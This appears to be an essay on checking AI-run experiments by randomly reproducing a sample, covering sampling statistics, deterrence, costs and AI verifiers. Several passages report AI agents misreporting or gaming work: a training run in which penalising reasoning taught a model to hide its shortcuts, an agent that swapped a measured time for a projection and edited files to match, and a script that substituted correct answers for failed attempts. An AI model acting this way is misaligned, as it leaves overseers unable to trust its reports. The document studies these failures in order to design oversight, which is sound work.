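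### Suspicious experiments and random ones

Experiments can be favoured because they look more likely to be wrong, as well as because they are important. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that people look at claims with warning signs, such as disagreement between automated checking tools or inconclusive results. The paper presents this as triage, not a guarantee. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will look sound.

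Suppose such warning signs flag 100 of the 1,000 experiments, and 40 of the 100 flawed experiments are among them. If the laboratory redoes 20 of the flagged experiments and draws the other 40 at random from the whole list, it should find about eight flawed experiments in the first group and four in the second. That total of 12 is twice what it would expect from a purely random sample of 60.

Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 20%, double the true rate. If the laboratory chose the 20 at random from the flagged experiments, it could include them in the estimate with the right weights. If someone picked them by judgement, their chance of selection is unknown, so the estimate should come from the random 40 alone, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points instead of 8.

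The random draws also let the laboratory test its warning signs. In this example, 60% of the flawed experiments have no flag, which the laboratory would never discover if it redid only suspicious cases. The random part includes about four flawed experiments a month, so even a rough estimate of that share would take most of a year. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some of their audits at random or by stratified sampling, to follow trends.

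### Experiments that share code

Agents working on the same project often reuse the same scripts, so their experiments tend to be right or wrong together. This matters if the laboratory draws whole projects and redoes several experiments from each, which is tempting because the researcher has to learn each project's code only once. The sample is then less informative than its size suggests. To get the precision of independent draws, the laboratory has to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

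1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of experiments redone per project and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0, a flaw in one experiment says nothing about the others in its project. If ρ is 1, a project's experiments are either all flawed or all sound.

If the laboratory redoes five experiments from each of 12 projects and the within-project correlation ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 60 reproductions then give only as much information as 33 independent ones, and matching 60 independent ones would take 108 at five per project. Redoing two experiments from each of 30 projects would give as much information as 50 independent ones, which looks like a sensible compromise. A simple random draw from the whole list avoids this loss of information because it spreads the sample across many projects.

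No value of ρ seems to have been published for AI-run experiments. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but its examples are groups of students. Experiments in an AI-run project may share a data-loading script, and a bug in that script could push ρ close to 1. A survey of diabetes patients, *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, notes that measuring more than one member of a group has no advantage if all its members are identical (ρ = 1). In that case, 60 reproductions from 12 projects would give only as much information as 12 reproductions, one from each project.

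Shared code also makes this month's error rate a less reliable guide to next month's. If half of the experiments depend on one script and an agent introduces a bug into it, the error rate could jump from 10% to more than 50% in a day, even if the laboratory had measured the earlier rate precisely.

Shared code makes errors easier to catch, though. If 50 of the 1,000 experiments have unrelated flaws, a random sample of 60 will include about three of them and miss the other 47. If all 50 have the same bug in the same script, the sample has a better than 95% chance of including at least one, and a researcher who traces the failure to the script can then look for every other experiment that used it. If the researcher only records that the reproduction failed, the other 49 will stay uncorrected.

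## Does the prospect of being checked change the work?

Redoing a small random sample corrects few errors directly. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, but they hope that the chance of an audit makes other filers more honest. The chance of being reproduced might improve AI-run experiments in the same way. The evidence for this comes from a simulation of human science and from audits of clinical trials, neither of which involves AI agents.

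### A simulation of random audits

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated 100 research groups competing to survive. Each group has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, and all of them start at 75. The simulation then repeats a cycle:

1. Each group tests a new hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. This is 62.5% at an effort of 75 and 100% at an effort of 1, so careless groups test more.
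2. One hypothesis in ten is true. Groups confirm 80% of the true ones, but they also "confirm" a false one with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2e), which is 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1.
3. Groups earn a reward for every positive result, whether or not it is right.
4. An older group closes. A group with high total rewards founds a new one, which inherits its level of effort, occasionally with a small random change.

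In these simulations, a group with an effort of 1 gets almost nine times as many positive results per cycle as a group with an effort of 75, although 88% of the low-effort group's positive results are false. Careless groups therefore start more new groups, and carelessness spreads without anyone deciding to cheat. Without audits, every group ended up at the minimum effort in all but 0.2% of runs.

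Barnett and colleagues then added audits. Every 75 cycles, auditors examine all the work of one group chosen at random from those with at least 50 papers, so they audit 1.35% of papers overall. If the group's false-positive rate is in the worst third, the group closes. Audited groups, the groups that founded them and the groups they founded also raise their effort by five points. With these audits, 71.4% of simulations avoided the spiral. The table shows how that figure changed with the design.

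| Version of the audits | Simulations that avoided the spiral |
|---|---|
| Standard version (1.35% of papers) | 71.4% |
| More audits (1.94% of papers) | 95.0% |
| Fewer audits (0.59% of papers) | 18.0% |
| No group closes | 90.0% |
| Nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
| Only audited groups raise their effort | 5.3% |
| Only related groups raise their effort | 42.6% |
| Effort rises by one point instead of five | 100% |
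| Effort rises by ten points instead of five | 9.3% |
| All groups start at an effort of 50 | 0% |

Almost all of the benefit in the simulation comes from the assumption that audits make people more careful. Without that assumption, the audits achieve almost nothing, even though they still close bad groups. The closures themselves make the results worse, probably because new groups descended from high-output groups take the vacant places. A laboratory therefore can't use the simulation to predict whether checks will change behaviour, only to explore what might follow if they did.

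In Barnett and colleagues' figures, the response of related groups had a larger effect than the audited groups' own effort, although they write the opposite. One audit can influence several related groups, and a group that becomes more careful alone falls behind its competitors. A ten-point rise in effort does so badly for the same reason: groups that become much more careful publish less, and quantity is still rewarded in the model.

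The simulation's most quoted benefit, a fall from 30.2 to 12.3 false positives per 100 papers with audits, comes from a different scenario. In that scenario, auditors cannot tell which findings are false, so they count visible mistakes, which appear in a quarter of the papers with false positives. Audits are less frequent, and effort rises by only one point in audited groups and half a point in related ones. Just over half of these simulations avoid the spiral. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12.3 to 41.5 without audits and 4.2 to 34.9 with them.

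None of these audits involves redoing an experiment, which Barnett and colleagues thought would take too long. Smaldino and McElreath, whose 2016 model they adapted, simulated random replication with severe penalties for groups whose positive findings failed to replicate. The penalties did not reverse the decline, because too many careless groups escaped them and kept their rewards. This suggests that an AI laboratory will achieve little by rejecting experiments that fail reproduction if nothing else about the work changes.

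Audits at this rate preserved good standards but could not restore them, as the zero in the last row shows, so a laboratory would do better to start checking before its standards slip. Barnett and colleagues consider their model naive and recommend a real trial, which they think would be useful with as few as five to ten groups.

### Audits of clinical trials

Since 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has routinely inspected the doctors who run drug trials. Inspectors compare the data in a company's application with the original records at the trial site. This is a form of tracing, since nobody repeats the trial.

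Glick, in *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, says that FDA audits cut serious deficiencies from 12% to 6% between 1977 and 1989. Glick also reports a marked fall in the seven years after peer groups began auditing trials sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, and concludes that audits deter bad practice. However, Glick has campaigned for data audits since the 1970s and gives no source for the FDA figures.

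Research that draws more directly on the FDA's records neither confirms nor contradicts Glick. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) covers all 9,481 inspections on the agency's list from July 1977 to the end of 2009, of which 3.9% led to official action, the most serious outcome. In 1997 the figure for inspections within the United States was 3.3%, according to the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999). These numbers would fit a long decline if "serious deficiencies" means the same as "official action", but Glick does not define the term.

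Less serious problems seem to have become rarer too. FDAnews reports that the share of routine data audits requiring no action rose from 16.9% in 1987–91 to 55.8% in 2007–11.

Even if the fall from 12% to 6% is real, deterrence is only one possible explanation. Another is that the FDA may have changed whom it inspected. Before 1972 it had inspected only about 40 investigators, all under suspicion, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Later inspections were mostly routine, but the FDA still did not choose investigators at random. The Office of Inspector General found that in the 1999 fiscal year the FDA inspected 468 of nearly 14,000 investigators and favoured sites with the most influence on a trial's result.

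A change in the mix of investigators inspected could produce the whole decline. Suppose inspectors always find serious problems in 30% of the investigators they suspect and 5% of the others. If the suspected share of those inspected falls from 28% to 4%, the overall rate falls from 12% to 6%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

The FDA may also have become more lenient. CenterWatch's *FDA Enforcement of Clinical Trial Violations Declining Under Trump* (2020) attributes a later drop in serious citations to weaker enforcement, not better trials. Or the agency may have barred some of the worst investigators, which would lower the rate without making anyone else more careful. Training or companies' own monitoring may also have improved over those 12 years for unrelated reasons.

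An AI laboratory could separate deterrence from these other explanations by randomly assigning half of its research teams a 10% chance of having each experiment redone and the other half a 2% chance. It would tell the teams their odds and compare the two groups' error rates. With 1,000 experiments a month, the laboratory would redo about 50 from the first half and 10 from the second, so detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% would take nearly four years. But software could check every experiment for missing logs or unreported runs, and a change in those might be visible within weeks.

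The FDA's experience also shows that findings can easily fail to reach the people who need them. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 publications from trials in which inspectors had found significant violations, and only three mentioned the violations. The Institute of Medicine describes six investigators guilty of serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. None of the companies that used the six had reported them to the FDA. An AI laboratory can avoid this by attaching the outcome of each reproduction to the original report, where anyone relying on the experiment will see it.

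### Who would become more careful?

Unlike a doctor who falsifies trial data, an AI agent has no career to lose, so checking can affect its work only through its instructions, its training, or the people who accept the work.

People are the most likely to respond as the deterrence argument predicts. If a researcher accepts 20 agent-run experiments a month and each has a 6% chance of selection, there is a 71% chance each month that someone will redo at least one of them. The FDA, by contrast, inspected about 3% of investigators in a year. If 10% of the researcher's experiments are flawed, however, a flawed one will be selected only about once every eight months.

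The researcher might respond by reading the agent's code, asking for more random seeds, or accepting fewer experiments. Less helpfully, they might avoid difficult questions, because simple experiments are easier to reproduce. If the laboratory still judges people by how many results they produce, careful researchers will fall behind, as the careful groups did in the simulation. The laboratory would have to reward people for sound experiments, including ones that find nothing.

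Instructions seem to be a weaker way to get careful work. *Into the Unknown* told its agents that every number had to trace back to a log entry, but most of their papers still failed the integrity check. Nobody seems to have tested whether warning an agent that a person may redo its experiment works any better. Even if it did, the agent might work carefully only when it believed the warning, so the laboratory should give every agent the same warning.

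Failed reproductions can make instructions more specific, though. After discovering the leaked paraphrases in the email experiment, the laboratory could tell its agents to set test data aside first or, better, have software separate it automatically. Either change would prevent the same mistake in every later experiment, including the ones nobody will check, without relying on deterrence.

### Training on failed reproductions

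A laboratory could also use the outcomes in training, rewarding the model when people reproduce its results and penalising it when they can't. This changes the model, and therefore every later experiment that uses it. The outcomes also provide information that a reviewer's approval doesn't, because errors tend to be in places reviewers overlook. If the duplicates experiment had received a good score in training for its tidy report, the model would have learned that its mistake was acceptable, which a failed re-implementation would have corrected.

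Training on these outcomes is difficult because there are only 60 a month and some of them are wrong. In the earlier example with a false-alarm rate of 15%, 43% of failures came from sound experiments, so penalizing failures would often punish good work. The model could also learn to avoid failures by making vaguer claims, without becoming more reliable. "Removing duplicates can affect accuracy" is much harder to refute than "removing duplicates raises accuracy by two points", but it is also less useful.

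Penalties can also teach a model to hide what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to openly discussing shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

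If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, had already described the risk.

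A penalty for a failed reproduction depends on the result of the experiment, while a penalty for bad reasoning depends on what the model wrote while thinking, but the laboratory can easily mix them up. Suppose an agent notes in its reasoning that it is skipping the last of ten seeds to save time, then reports ten. If a researcher finds the note and the laboratory penalises the agent, the model may learn to run all ten seeds, or it may learn to leave out the note. The laboratory can reduce this risk by basing the penalty only on records that its software makes automatically, such as the list of runs launched, and never on the agent's reasoning.

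Training a model on reproductions also makes the sample a less reliable measure of its errors. A lower failure rate afterwards may mean that the model makes fewer errors, or that its remaining errors are of kinds that reproduction doesn't reveal. The gap between measured and actual improvement can be large. Chen and colleagues' agents produced a training method that did well on the benchmark they had optimised but failed on two similar ones.

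Even choosing between models produces a milder version of this effect. Suppose a laboratory tests five versions of an agent with 60 reproductions each and picks the one with the fewest failures. If all five really have an error rate of 10%, the winner will typically appear to have a rate of about 5% or 6%, through luck alone. The laboratory needs a new sample to estimate the winner's real error rate.

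One compromise is to split the sample, using 20 of the 60 experiments for training and 40 for measurement. This stops the model from learning about the 40 measured experiments, but it can still learn what researchers usually check. The 40 would be a better test if researchers redid them differently, for instance by replicating them with new data and only re-implementing the 20 used for training.

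For most laboratories, keeping the whole sample out of training looks like the better choice. Sixty outcomes add little to a training run, but they may be the only unbiased evidence about errors that every other check has missed. The laboratory can still learn from the failures. If several involve data leakage, for example, it can train the model on thousands of small practice tasks where leakage is an easy mistake and software can check the answer. Random samples from the following months would then show whether leakage had become rarer in real experiments or only in the practice tasks.

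## What does it cost to redo an experiment?

Re-running someone's code takes hours, re-implementing a machine-learning paper takes days or weeks, and repeating a biology experiment can take years. Nobody seems to have published how much time or money people need to redo AI-run experiments, so the measured figures come from journals, a benchmark and replication projects for research done by humans.

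### Measured costs at each depth

The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* pays a graduate student to re-run the code behind each empirical paper before publication. Eubank (2016), in *Lessons from a Decade of Replications*, puts the work at about six hours, or $180, per paper. Of the 24 papers Eubank checked between 2012 and 2015, 13 had code that would not run without errors, and 14 reported results that differed from their own code's output. Some differences were rounding errors, but others were coefficients with the wrong sign. The authors knew that the journal would check their code, but this evidently did not make them careful enough.

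Other journals spend somewhat more. The *American Journal of Political Science* needs about eight person-hours per manuscript, including preparing the files for public release, according to Inside Higher Ed. The American Economic Association relies on undergraduates. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) reports that 15 to 20 students are active in a typical week, for up to ten hours each, at a starting wage of $13.45 an hour. Their lab now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor. If every student worked the full ten hours all year, each article would take 20 to 26 hours, or roughly $300 in wages, plus the cost of supervisors and about 20 hours of training for each student.

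Missing files and uninstalled software cause many of the problems in these checks. An agent's work should be quicker to re-run if the laboratory has saved the whole software environment along with the code.

Re-implementation needs more time and more expertise. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They say this takes a human expert at least several days. For comparison, they recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts met 41.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, after 48 hours. Those hours include time when experiments ran unattended, so the labour was less than six full working days. But the participants could use AI assistants, and work without them might have taken longer.

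Someone also has to decide whether a reproduction succeeded. Grading a single PaperBench attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours, and writing the list of requirements took weeks per paper. A single AI-run experiment is much smaller than these papers, which average more than 400 graded requirements each. A plausible guess is that reproducing a typical experiment and comparing the result with the original would take three working days.

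Calendar time can be much longer, as an older record shows. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, could work out the start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successes. The median time was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, because some papers took years. One person did the work on and off, so these figures can't be converted into labour costs. Raff estimates that papers with excellent readability took less than a quarter as long to reproduce, while those with low readability took almost four times as long. This suggests that a laboratory could save labour by requiring its agents to describe their experiments clearly before anyone redoes them.

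Replications with new data vary the most in how much money and time they take. In the cancer biology project, Errington and colleagues spent about $53,000 per experiment. On average, it took 197 weeks to go from choosing a paper to having the replication study accepted, including 61 weeks before laboratory work began. *Eleven years of student replication projects* describes a Stanford class in which each graduate student replicates a published finding within ten weeks, usually by recruiting participants online. Many AI-run experiments are closer to the class projects, because the new data can be downloaded or generated in an afternoon.

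Published budgets can also leave out much of the labour. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a project that depended on volunteers, and reports that a €43,000 grant covered only part of the project's cost.

### Producing the work is now the cheap part

In human science, a replication usually costs less than the original study. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), by the US think tank IFP, estimates that replicating a biomedical paper costs about $75,000, a quarter of the $300,000 it takes to produce one. The true share is probably higher, because IFP started from the cancer project's figure of $53,000 and treated it as the cost per paper. Errington and colleagues report that figure per experiment, and they completed about two experiments for each paper they finished work on.

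For AI-run experiments, the ratio is often reversed. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested took 1,943 hours to produce 135 papers, or about 14 hours each. Agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a GPU allowance for each project, and spent less than half of the credits. The experts who graded the resulting papers needed days for each review.

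Smaller projects cost even less. In most of its runs, *RSIGym* (2026) gave agents $500 to train and test a language model they were trying to improve. This did not cover running the agents themselves. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) gave agents three hours to design an evaluation of other models, with $100 for their own running costs and $100 for testing.

Suppose a researcher costs $1,000 a day including overheads, which is probably low for a leading AI company. Three days of re-implementation then cost $3,000, six times the standard RSIGym budget. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project that used more than $15,000 worth of models in its first four weeks and produced research faster than its authors could review it. That $15,000 would pay for five re-implementations.

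At these prices, redoing an ordinary experiment is hard to justify by the errors it corrects. IFP compares the cost of a replication with the wasted follow-up research it prevents. For a typical biomedical paper with an 11% chance of being overturned, it estimates a saving of 16 cents per dollar spent. That assumes a replication costs a quarter as much as a new study. If it cost six times as much as a new study, the saving would be less than one cent. For an influential paper that specialists already doubt, the estimated saving is $7.77 per dollar. These numbers are only a rough guide, because AI laboratories don't build on results in the way biologists do. But they suggest that redoing a random sample is worth the money only for what it shows about the experiments nobody redid.

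### A budget for 60 experiments a month

Sixty re-implementations at three days each take 180 person-days. With 20 working days in a month, that is nine full-time researchers, who cost $180,000 a month. The re-implementations take almost six times as much labour as reading all 1,000 reports for fifteen minutes each.

The table gives the number of full-time researchers needed for other sample sizes and workloads. A sample of 240 would halve the margin of error.

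| Working days per experiment | 30 a month | 60 a month | 240 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a careful re-run) | 1.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 60 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 120 |

These figures don't include time spent investigating failures. If 28% of the 60 reproductions fail, as in the earlier example, and each failure takes two more days to trace, the laboratory needs almost 11 researchers instead of nine. Redoing all 1,000 experiments at three days each would take 150 researchers.

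A laboratory with 200 researchers could split the 180 days among them, at less than one day per person per month. But each person would redo an experiment only about once every three months and would have to relearn the procedure each time. Coordinating them would also take effort. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Neves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenges of managing teams across a whole country in a project to replicate at least 60 biomedical experiments. A permanent team would be faster, but the people who rely on the results would learn less.

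Computing is usually a smaller expense than staff. Computing for 60 experiments at $500 each would cost $30,000, a sixth of the salary bill. Researchers also don't need to repeat the search that led to a result. In Chen and colleagues' study, a search typically took about 150 half-hour training runs, or 75 hours. Retraining the winning model five times would take two and a half hours.

Large training runs are the exception. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a run that uses 1,000 GPUs for a week costs about $500,000, more than twice as much as everything else in the month's programme. If ten of the 1,000 experiments are this large and each has a 6% chance of selection, the laboratory will spend an average of $300,000 a month redoing them. Lowering their chance to 1% would cut this to $50,000, but each selected run would count as 100 experiments, so a single flawed one would add ten percentage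 points to that month's estimated error rate. The laboratory would do better to report large runs separately and check most of them in cheaper ways.

### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to cut the cost is to redo the experiment on a smaller scale, with fewer runs, less data or a smaller model. Using fewer runs makes false alarms more likely, where a correct result fails to reproduce. Suppose an agent used 20 training runs per condition to measure a gain of two percentage points, with a margin of error of one point. With five runs per condition, the margin is two points, and a researcher will fail to find a clear gain about half the time even if the agent was right.

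The Stanford class's budget sometimes forced this compromise, and the median replication had 86% as many participants as the original study. Errington and colleagues instead planned an average of 30 animals per animal experiment, compared with 24 in the originals, to have a good chance of detecting the original effects.

A rerun with a smaller model may skip the code that contains the error, such as the part that divides training among many GPUs. The effect may also exist only in large models, in which case a mismatch doesn't show that the agent was wrong. Smaller models are most useful for testing claims that should hold at any size, such as the claim that removing duplicate reviews improves accuracy.

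A laboratory can also redo only the central claim of each report. The cancer project did this, choosing an average of 3.6 experiments per paper. The resulting error rate applies only to central claims, and the rate for other claims will be higher if agents take more care over headline results, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect Claude Opus 5.5 does. The laboratory should decide which claim is central before anyone starts work, or people may choose whichever is easiest to redo.

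Reproducers could also write the new code without running it. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, which removes the need for GPUs and cuts the cost of automated grading by about 85%. For the one model they compared, scores on this version and the full one correlated at only 0.48, so code that looks right is weak evidence that the results will match.

Tracing reports before re-implementing any experiments seems to be the best use of researchers' time. If it takes two hours to trace a report's numbers and claimed runs back to the execution record, the laboratory could trace 200 randomly chosen experiments in 50 person-days and re-implement 30 of them in another 90. The total of 140 person-days would require seven researchers instead of nine, and it would give a much better estimate of how often agents misreport their work. However, the estimate of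 errors that only re-implementation reveals would be less precise. If the rate of these errors is near 10%, the margin of error would rise from about 8 percentage points to 11.

The laboratory should choose the 30 at random from all 200, including those that passed, because tracing would find nothing wrong with cases like the duplicates experiment.

Cheaper staff can do the shallow checks, since undergraduates can re-run code and trace numbers after a short training course, but re-implementation requires people who could have designed the experiment. Automation might not be cheaper at first. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a $10 million pilot to build an AI system that re-runs authors' code and looks for errors in it. Including development, that is about $670 for each of the planned 15,000 papers, well above the $180 that Eubank reports for a re-run by a student.

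### Waiting for the result

A check that takes little work can still cause a long delay. Inside Higher Ed reports that verification at the *American Journal of Political Science* takes eight hours of work but adds a median of 53 days to publication. The first verification report takes a median of 20 days, and authors spend much of the remaining time revising their files. Science Editor (2019) gives a similar average delay of 50 to 65 days. An AI laboratory with complete execution records can avoid most of the correspondence about files, but its experiments can still wait in a queue to be checked.

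While a person spends three days re-implementing an experiment, an agent working around the clock at the average pace in *Into the Unknown* could finish five more papers based on the result being checked.

Whether follow-up work should wait for a reproduction depends on how much the work would cost to undo. Suppose 10% of experiments are flawed and a reproduction catches 80% of the flaws. Waiting then has an 8% chance of preventing a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if undoing the follow-up work would cost more than 12.5 times as much as the delay. If a three-day pause costs $2,000, the threshold is $25,000. Most follow-up experiments fall well below that and can go ahead. But a laboratory about to start a $500,000 training run based on a single result should have that result reproduced first, even if it was not in the random sample.

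Using a result before it has been replicated and revising later works only if people act on a failed replication. IFP estimates that a failed replication reduces citations of the original paper by only about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years. For a fairly influential paper with a 20% chance of being overturned, IFP finds that replication is a 36% better use of money than new research three years after publication, but 29% worse after six years. By then, much of the research that relies on the paper has already been done. When agents produce follow-up work in hours, a result could lose most of its influence on new work within weeks.

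A laboratory can revise its results more easily than a scientific field can, because its software can record which experiments used which earlier results. When a reproduction fails, the software can flag everything that depends on the original result and alert the people using it. Agents can then repeat most of the affected experiments for a few hundred dollars each, which makes revising later a much better option than it is in biology.

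## Could AI systems do the reproducing instead?

AI systems can already do much of this work, and unlike people they can check every experiment. If 100 of a month's 1,000 experiments are flawed, an AI verifier that recognised only half of the flaws would find 50, while people redoing a random sample of 60 experiments would find about six. But people couldn't tell from the verifier's output whether it had caught half of the flaws or nearly all of them, so they still have to redo some experiments to find out.

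### How good the checkers have become

Some of the best evidence for AI checking comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich had AI generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than its researchers could afford to have people review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) to find out whether AI could review them. CRED measures a verifier's recall, the share of planted errors it finds.

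The first reasoning models, about 18 months before the study, caught around 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The cheapest way to catch half the errors cost about 90 times less than a year earlier.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, as most of the AI-written papers in *Into the Unknown* did. A verifier can also get high recall by flagging everything, so precision, the share of flags that are right, matters just as much. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. They also found that verifiers' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers a person can safely skip.

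Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Models rarely found the same errors again when they repeated the task. But o3 dates from 2025, when recall on CRED was also low, so this result doesn't show that today's models would do much worse on natural errors than on planted ones.

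### Reading a report and running its code

AI verifiers do much better when they can use an experiment's code and data. The largest test of this is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each.

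Referees that read only the text could barely tell broken drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. That is a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 38%. Correcting an estimated error rate for these mistakes means dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1/16 here, so any sampling error would be multiplied by 16.

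A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. The results overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major (about half) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (a fifth). The referees could not have known which criticisms would overturn the conclusion without running the analyses.

Reading the code also helped. While the referees were unavailable, the agent that edited the journal examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent discovered that benchmark answers had leaked into its own study, and it withdrew the paper. Accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it.

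*DiscoveryAgent* found a similar gap between reading a report and examining the record behind it. An AI auditor looked for 25 corrupted claims among 50. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the execution record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Even with a full record, auditors missed errors when the evidence was scattered across several files or when summaries mixed up different versions of a model. A laboratory that wants AI to check its experiments should therefore keep well-organised records.

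Rerunning code can check a result's numbers but not its interpretation. Agents in the 936-agent study reliably recomputed one another's numbers, but 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. If most agents make this mistake themselves, they may also miss it when reviewing other agents' work.

### Agents that redo the experiment

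Agents are already good at re-running machine-learning experiments. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers using the papers' released code. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 89.2% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.6%. When another agent had first repaired the code and written a guide to running it, the rates rose to 94.7% and 90.8%. With the original code, Opus 5 cost about $97 in model fees per paper, for an average of 29 results each.

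These rates measure how often an agent confirms a correct result, not how often it would catch a wrong one, because the benchmark includes only results that people had already reproduced, about 70% of those originally selected. Opus 5's failures are therefore false alarms, at a rate of about 11%. If 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 experiments were sound, an agent like this would wrongly fail about 97 of the sound ones, or about 48 with the repaired code, and people would have to separate those from the real flaws.

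Re-implementation is much harder for agents. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one central result to reproduce from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code, though with no fixed budget of computing time.

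None of these four agents was among the strongest available, so the rates understate what AI can do. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted computing time on average, so lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Better models may well stop doing this, but until they do, an agent's failed re-implementation is very weak evidence against the original result.

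A successful reproduction can also mislead if the AI is biased towards the expected answer. Holtdirk and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse social-science data, and it usually reached the published conclusion. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones, but at only 0.11 with those of human analysts who had reanalysed the same 82 studies. Removing the methods section from the paper, or giving the model only the abstract, barely changed how often it matched the original effect size. Perhaps the model could work out a sensible analysis from the data, but it was always told which claim it was testing and may have chosen analyses that supported that claim.

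A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving the AI verifier the question, the data and the method description, and hiding the result until the verifier has submitted its own. Wang et al. and Salunkhe et al. both let their agents see the published number.

### AI auditors against human labels

Wang and colleagues also had AI auditors check whether each matching number came from a genuine run of the intended experiment. In one case, an agent had replaced a measured time of 32.5 seconds with a projection of 206 seconds and edited its files to agree with the projection. The original measurement would also have counted as a match, so the auditors could detect the substitution only by checking the record.

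Two people checked 818 of these results, including ones that neither auditor had flagged, and judged 39 invalid. Codex caught 31 of the 39, a recall of 79.5%, and Claude caught 24, or 61.5%. Each auditor wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid results. The errors in the 39 invalid results arose naturally, so these figures are probably a better guide to everyday checking than recall on planted errors. But all 818 results came from eight papers, and results from the same paper often share code, so recall on other papers could be quite different.

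False alarms are a bigger problem when the question calls for judgement. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of the errors are the AI's own. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first on the list concerns a claim that galaxy simulations match observations. Torrey thinks the claim's wording is perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the AI's correction gives too much weight to a calibration method the field generally avoids.

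Torrey chose papers that were already familiar, so these examples don't show what share of the 872 are false alarms. If specialists examined 60 of them chosen at random, they could estimate that share, and the dispute would no longer have to rely on a few examples. They would also need to examine some papers the AI had passed, because checking only its flags can't show what it missed.

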